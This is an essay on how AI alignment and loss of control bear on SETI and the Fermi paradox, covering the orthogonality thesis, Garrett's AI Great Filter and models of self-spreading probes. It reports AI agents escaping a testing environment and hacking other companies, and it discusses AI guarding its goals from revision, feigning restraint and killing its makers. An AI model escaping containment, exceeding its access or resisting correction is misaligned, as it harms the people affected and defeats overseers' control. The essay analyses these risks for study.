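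AI has advanced quickly, as these writers expected, which gives them some support as of 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that its AI was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. Anthropic also warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Shostak had used the word "successors" for machines that people build.

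Control over AI is openly disputed. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. This was a serious failure of containment, but not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because that would require regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed it. In the text, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories warned of a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that companies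 and countries alike face "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down on their own. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they wanted to be able to slow development if necessary but didn't call for a pause, and that they disagreed among themselves.

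In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further. They warned that digital infrastructure and other essential systems are in danger unless researchers can reliably stop their models from "going rogue". They urged the companies to work together instead of rushing to build highly capable systems before solving alignment and safety problems.

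These documents support both sides of the argument about competition. The employees describe the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues wrote about, and they work at companies subject to it. But they and the legislators are also trying to resist that pressure, and *Why do we need social singularity?* says such scenarios ignore this kind of resistance. We don't know yet whether they will succeed.

Even a clear result on Earth would be weak evidence of how often other civilizations keep control of AI. Suppose humans permanently lost control tomorrow. That would be good evidence that loss of control can happen, but very weak evidence that it nearly always does. Someone who had initially treated every frequency of loss from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would now estimate that about two thirds of civilizations lose control. But they would give only about a 2 percent chance to the frequency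 being above 99 percent, up from 1 percent before.

We would learn even less from another century of human control, because humans could still lose control in the century after that. A few decades of controlling computers, most of them not very capable, set only a low minimum on how long control can last, just as a century of radio sets only a low minimum on *L*.

We should also expect to find ourselves in the present situation whether civilizations usually keep control of their machines or lose it. Every civilization that loses control first goes through a period when its machines are getting smarter, people are arguing about them and nobody has lost control yet. Civilizations that keep control for a billion years probably go through the same period.

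## Whether SETI's conclusions depend on alignment

We can't tell from our own situation how often makers keep control of their machines, but for much of SETI's work this may not matter. Nearly every civilization might have solved the alignment problem, so that its machines pursued what their makers valued, or nearly every one might have failed. In both cases, astronomers would be looking for machines that need energy and raw materials, give off heat and tolerate vacuum. Landauer's limit applies whether a machine is devoted to its makers' happiness or to making paperclips, and Shostak's advice to search near energy sources and in cold clouds is equally good for finding either.

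Ellery (2025) applies this sort of reasoning in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*. A self-replicating probe needs metals and power, and Ellery thinks the Moon would be an ideal manufacturing base. The probe could build nuclear reactors there from lunar materials, and these would have left telltale ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137. We could measure those ratios without knowing the probe's goals.

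Ellery also suggests that the probe might have buried a gift on the Moon in exchange for the resources it used. An obvious choice would be a universal constructor, a machine that can build other machines, including copies of itself. This prediction does depend on the probe's goals, because a probe that gives something in return must have some sense of fairness or expect to trade with us later. A probe whose only goal was to make more probes would leave the reactor waste but no gift.

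The goals of intelligent machines also affect how easily we could detect them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) cites an infrared survey that found no obvious case of a galaxy whose inhabitants had turned much of its starlight into waste heat. This is much stronger evidence against machines that seek all the energy they can get than against machines with modest aims, which could spread by small probes and use little power.

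### The orthogonality thesis

SETI writers also predict what the machines will do. Dick expects them to seek knowledge above all, and Ćirković expects them to prefer efficiency to expansion. Schneider thinks most will ignore us but fears that a few won't. Dick and Ćirković base their predictions largely on how advanced the machines are, as though machines at a certain level of development would have certain goals.

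The orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's 2012 paper holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. This skill would be as useful to a machine whose final goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay as to one whose final goal was to cure diseases.

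Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very unintelligent machine may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one whose main goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally common, or that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose.

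One argument for the thesis draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn everything about the universe without acquiring a new final goal. Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a machine might have an existing desire strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without forming them.

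Bostrom also discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be very good at planning.

Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that anyone, even a giant insect, would find her attractive. Scientists who assume that alien machines will love knowledge may also be mistaking a human preference for a universal one.

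Dick could reply that knowledge helps with nearly any goal, though it helps only if it could change an agent's decisions. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would study nearby stars as sources of energy and possible threats. It would have no reason to be interested in our music, or to answer a message once it had decided we were harmless.

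Efficiency is also a means, and it can be combined with expansion, because a machine that gets more computing from each unit of energy can get still more by collecting more energy. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might use additional resources to check its count repeatedly if it had no better use for them. Ćirković's compact civilizations would therefore need some reason besides efficiency to stay small.

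### Whether old machines would come to agree

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching given goals. But a machine with general intelligence could also reflect on its goals, and might decide that a goal such as counting sand was pointless.

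*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) suggests picturing a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine revises it. The question is where such points end up. The answer matters a lot to SETI, whose machines may have been revising their goals for a billion years:

| Where revised goals settle | Effect of the makers' choices | What SETI could predict |
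|---|---|---|
| At one point, such as an objectively true morality | None in the long run | All old machines want the same thing |
| At one of a few points | They affect which point the machine reaches | A short list of possible goals |
| Almost anywhere | They could last indefinitely | Very little without knowing the makers |

If all machines eventually converged on the same goals, alignment would hardly matter to astronomers, because every civilization's machines would end up wanting the same things. It would still matter enormously to the makers, who might die before their machine's morals improved. Dick would also have to show that the machines would converge on a love of knowledge. If there were a few sets of goals on which machines could settle, alignment would require finding out which were good and starting the machine where its goals would drift toward a good one.

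Bostrom replies that a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral facts. It also has a reason to protect its present goals from revision. Nobody has observed a superintelligence revising its goals, so there is little evidence about which row of the table is right. I think the first row is the hardest to believe, because it requires machines with very different starting goals and designs all to end up agreeing.

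*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The counterexamples don't affect the weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. But the strong version may be the relevant one for SETI, because the machines it looks for share a galaxy. If the oldest civilization in the galaxy destroyed any machine that tried to expand, the remaining machines would all be restrained, or at least pretend to be, however intelligent they were.

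### What aligned machines would want

An aligned machine would take its aims from makers who had evolved. Bostrom suggests that members of an intelligent social species might be loyal to their own group, resent free-riders and worry about their reputations. If alignment usually succeeded, biology might be a better guide to alien machines than the theory of computation. The machines might also be curious about their neighbours if their makers were.

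Zuckerman suggests that makers might train an AI to experience emotions, including curiosity, and that interest in interstellar communication might then persist even after AI had taken over their world. That AI would have inherited one of its makers' aims without caring enough about their safety or freedom. Optimists about contact therefore don't need to assume that most civilizations solve the whole alignment problem.

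But an aligned machine could also endanger other civilizations. Ellery describes a defensive reason for sending out probes, to gather military intelligence about other civilizations. Ellery argues that if two civilizations know nothing about each other and will meet only once, each does best by destroying the other, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A machine that cared deeply about its makers' safety might reason this way. The argument is weaker if the civilizations expect to deal with each other repeatedly, since each can then punish betrayal.

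Ivliev argues that expansion is rational for many different goals, because a single catastrophe could destroy a civilization that stays in one place. The condition for sending out backups is

$$pV > c.$$

Here *p* is the chance per billion years of such a catastrophe, *V* is how much the civilization values its survival, knowledge and biological heritage, and *c* is the energy required as a share of its energy budget. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. So *c* is tiny for a civilization that can build such probes.

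Alignment affects *V*. An aligned machine might load its probes with its makers' genomes and embryos, whereas a misaligned one would probably copy only itself. Either would have a reason to launch probes, but Ivliev's prediction that expansion will be "partly biological" depends on the machine valuing biological life. The inequality also omits the danger from the probes, which Ivliev discusses separately and expects civilizations to manage with audits and limits on replication.

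### Misaligned AI and Fermi's paradox

If civilizations build AI that kills them, that would explain what happened to them but not the silence of the galaxy, because the AI would still exist. It would have the same reasons as other powerful agents to gather resources, and it could cross interstellar space more easily than its makers could. We would still need to explain why we see no sign of it.

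Walton, in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, finds it contrived to suppose that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its creators but would then never expand. Walton is responding to Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who argued in *Scientific American* in 2024 that machine evolution won't involve natural selection and so needn't be aggressive or expansionist. Walton replies that copies of an AI in different parts of the galaxy couldn't keep each other up to date, because signals travel no faster than light. The copies would gradually diverge and compete, and natural selection would begin again.

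This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an expanding AI would stay uniform, but it also gives an AI a reason not to expand. If its colonies might turn into rivals, it has its own alignment problem, and a cautious AI might stay at home. Ellery thinks engineers could prevent such drift with error-correcting codes and a limit on how many generations of copies a probe can produce. If these methods work, an AI has less reason to stay at home. Even if they fail, caution will keep the galaxy free of probes only if every AI notices the danger and acts on it, since one careless AI would be enough to fill it.

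The chance of an AI spreading would have to be very small. Suppose that a thousand civilizations close enough to reach us had built superintelligent AI. For an even chance that none had spread, each AI could have at most about a one in 1,400 chance of spreading.

Even if AIs tend to break down, that does little to resolve the Fermi Paradox. In the forum thread *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, the commenter turchin points out that before an AI crashed, it might release simple, non-evolving probes that would keep spreading without it. Another commenter replies that most goals don't require such probes. That may be true, but to resolve the paradox it would have to be true of nearly every AI ever built.

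Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the problem to other galaxies. Kipping's model has three inputs: how often a self-spreading technology arises in a galaxy, how fast it travels and when the first one could have appeared. The fraction of galaxies that it has taken over is

$$f = 1-e^{-X},$$

where *X* is the average number of separate outbreaks that would have reached a given galaxy by now. Suppose the technology travels at a tenth of the speed of light and could first have appeared 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. After allowing for the expansion of the universe, Kipping finds that it would have filled half the universe if it had arisen about once per million galaxies. Ten times as many outbreaks would have filled more than 99.9 percent.

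In the model, a galaxy that has been taken over no longer produces observers like us. We could therefore only find ourselves in one of the remaining galaxies, so our existence is weaker evidence than it might seem that outbreaks are rare.

Kipping doesn't divide the outbreaks by motive, but it's easy to do. If λ is the rate at which they arise in a galaxy, then

$$\lambda = r\,[\,a s_a + (1-a)s_m\,].$$

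Here *r* is the rate at which superintelligent AIs arise, *a* is the fraction of them that are aligned, *s*<sub>a</sub> is the chance that an aligned AI will spread, and *s*<sub>m</sub> is the chance that a misaligned one will. The silence limits only λ. If aligned and misaligned AIs are equally likely to spread, *a* drops out of the equation, and we can learn nothing from the silence about how often alignment succeeds.

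Misalignment can explain the silence only if nearly all AIs are misaligned and almost none of the misaligned ones spread. If anything, I expect misaligned AIs to spread more often than aligned ones, since some aligned AIs would share their makers' scruples about taking over other civilizations' planets.

The forum post *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* treats the empty sky as evidence that AIs tend to suppress expansion by force. It argues that if AI that left people free to pursue their own ambitions reliably led to flourishing, "the sky would look different." But this argument requires *r* to be fairly large, because if hardly any civilizations have ever existed, the sky would be empty whatever their AIs were like.

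Misaligned AI is a better explanation of why nobody has contacted us, since a machine with no interest in other minds wouldn't broadcast. But an aligned machine might also stay silent to protect its makers.

### Garrett's Great Filter

The most direct attempt to explain the silence by AI is by Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. A Great Filter is a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a lasting, widespread civilization. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) credits the term to Robin Hanson. Dick and Shostak pass quickly over the failure of control, but in Garrett's paper it is part of the argument:

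1. Other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way.
2. They develop AI, and later superintelligent AI, early in their technical history.
3. Settling other planets takes them longer, so they still live on one planet when AI becomes dangerous.
4. AI then destroys almost all of them within a century or two of their becoming detectable.

Garrett describes two ways AI might destroy the civilization that made it. In the first, rival groups use AI as a weapon before it is superintelligent. Machines make decisions so quickly that a conflict escalates far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys both the makers and their AI. In the second, a superintelligent AI outpaces all oversight, with consequences that are "unlikely to be aligned with biological interests or ethics". It might see its makers as a nuisance and release a virus to kill them.

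Only the war explains the silence, because the superintelligence would still exist after the virus. Garrett's conclusions mention the end of both biological and post-biological civilizations, but Garrett gives no reason why the superintelligence should die too. Garrett also says that a post-biological civilization would be especially well suited to exploring space and could spread through the galaxy. So the filter works only if almost every civilization destroys itself before it builds a superintelligence. The war doesn't require misaligned AI, because the weapons might do exactly what their owners told them to do.

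Garrett estimates *L* at 100 to 200 years and puts it into the Drake equation. With 0.1 for the astronomical factors combined, and an optimistic 0.1 for the factors covering life, intelligence and technology, the result is

$$N \approx 0.01\,L \approx 1\text{–}2.$$

One or two civilizations in the galaxy would be very hard to find, so the estimate is consistent with the failure of searches so far. But Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller for the second 0.1. If that factor were one in a million, civilizations could last a million years each and the galaxy would still usually contain none. The failure of searches is therefore not much evidence that *L* is short.

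The optimistic numbers also require an extremely strict filter. They imply that a new civilization appears about once a century, which adds up to ten million in a billion years if the rate is steady. If just one in a million got through the filter, there would have been ten survivors, any of which might have colonized the galaxy.

Garrett concludes that humans urgently need global regulation of AI and settlements on other planets, so that some people would survive if AI destroyed the rest. But Garrett also expects regulation to be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", because some countries will bend the rules and AI will advance faster than the rules can. The filter is another reason for pessimism, since it can explain the silence only if regulation rarely works. Many of those ten million civilizations presumably saw the danger and tried to regulate AI, and nearly all of them must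 have failed. The case for regulation is stronger without the astronomical argument, since the dangers on Earth are reason enough to regulate AI.

Ellery replies that the filter is irrelevant to Fermi's paradox if a civilization builds self-replicating probes before the filter destroys it, because the probes carry on spreading. Garrett's argument therefore works only if AI becomes deadly before it can run a probe. Ellery notes that a probe needs a fairly capable AI, and wants that AI constrained so that it can't do harm.

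Ivliev agrees with Garrett that AI may destroy civilizations, but places the crucial threshold later, when AI can run and extend industry in space without much help from its makers. Ivliev guesses that humans are 50 to 200 years from this point. After it, sending probes takes so few resources that some civilization would surely do it. Ivliev therefore concludes that probably no old, stable civilization in our part of the galaxy ever reached this threshold.

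Ivliev lists AI alignment among the difficulties that might have stopped alien civilizations from sending probes, along with governance, autonomous manufacturing and keeping industry going in space. But a misaligned AI could build industry in space too. Alignment failures therefore explain why no probes have come only if such failures usually destroy the machines as well as their makers.

### Alignment in the SETI papers of 2025 and 2026

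Few recent SETI papers seem to treat alignment as something that could vary between civilizations. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv, limited to 2025 and 2026, combined SETI or Fermi's paradox with alignment, misaligned superintelligence and AI-led expansion, and returned only a handful of papers that come close to doing so. Another search, with no date limit, added orthogonality and returned only papers on AI safety. This was not a systematic review, and it could easily have missed papers that use other terms.

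Zuckerman comes closest to addressing control, by allowing that an AI's makers may or may not keep it. Curtis and colleagues touch on alignment only in their clause about inherited motivations.

Ivliev comes closest to addressing how SETI's conclusions depend on an AI's goals, in a reply to an article that Sergey Popov published in May 2026. According to Ivliev, Popov argues that civilizations will delegate complex decisions to AI, which will see no point in colonizing the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev answers that "rationality is goal-relative", so an AI that rejected an empire might still want backups. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, but Ivliev doesn't consider how the predictions would change if most AIs were misaligned.

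Kipping deliberately assumes no particular mechanism or motive, arguing that assumptions about advanced behaviour "often age poorly", as the belief in Martian canals did. *Imagining the Alien* suggests that the goals of advanced aliens may be beyond our understanding. If so, knowing that a machine was aligned with its makers wouldn't help us much, because we wouldn't understand what they wanted either.

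Garrett's 2025 paper on the detection window uses the word "alignment" in its conclusions to refer to the short period when a civilization that is searching and one that is still developing have similar technology.
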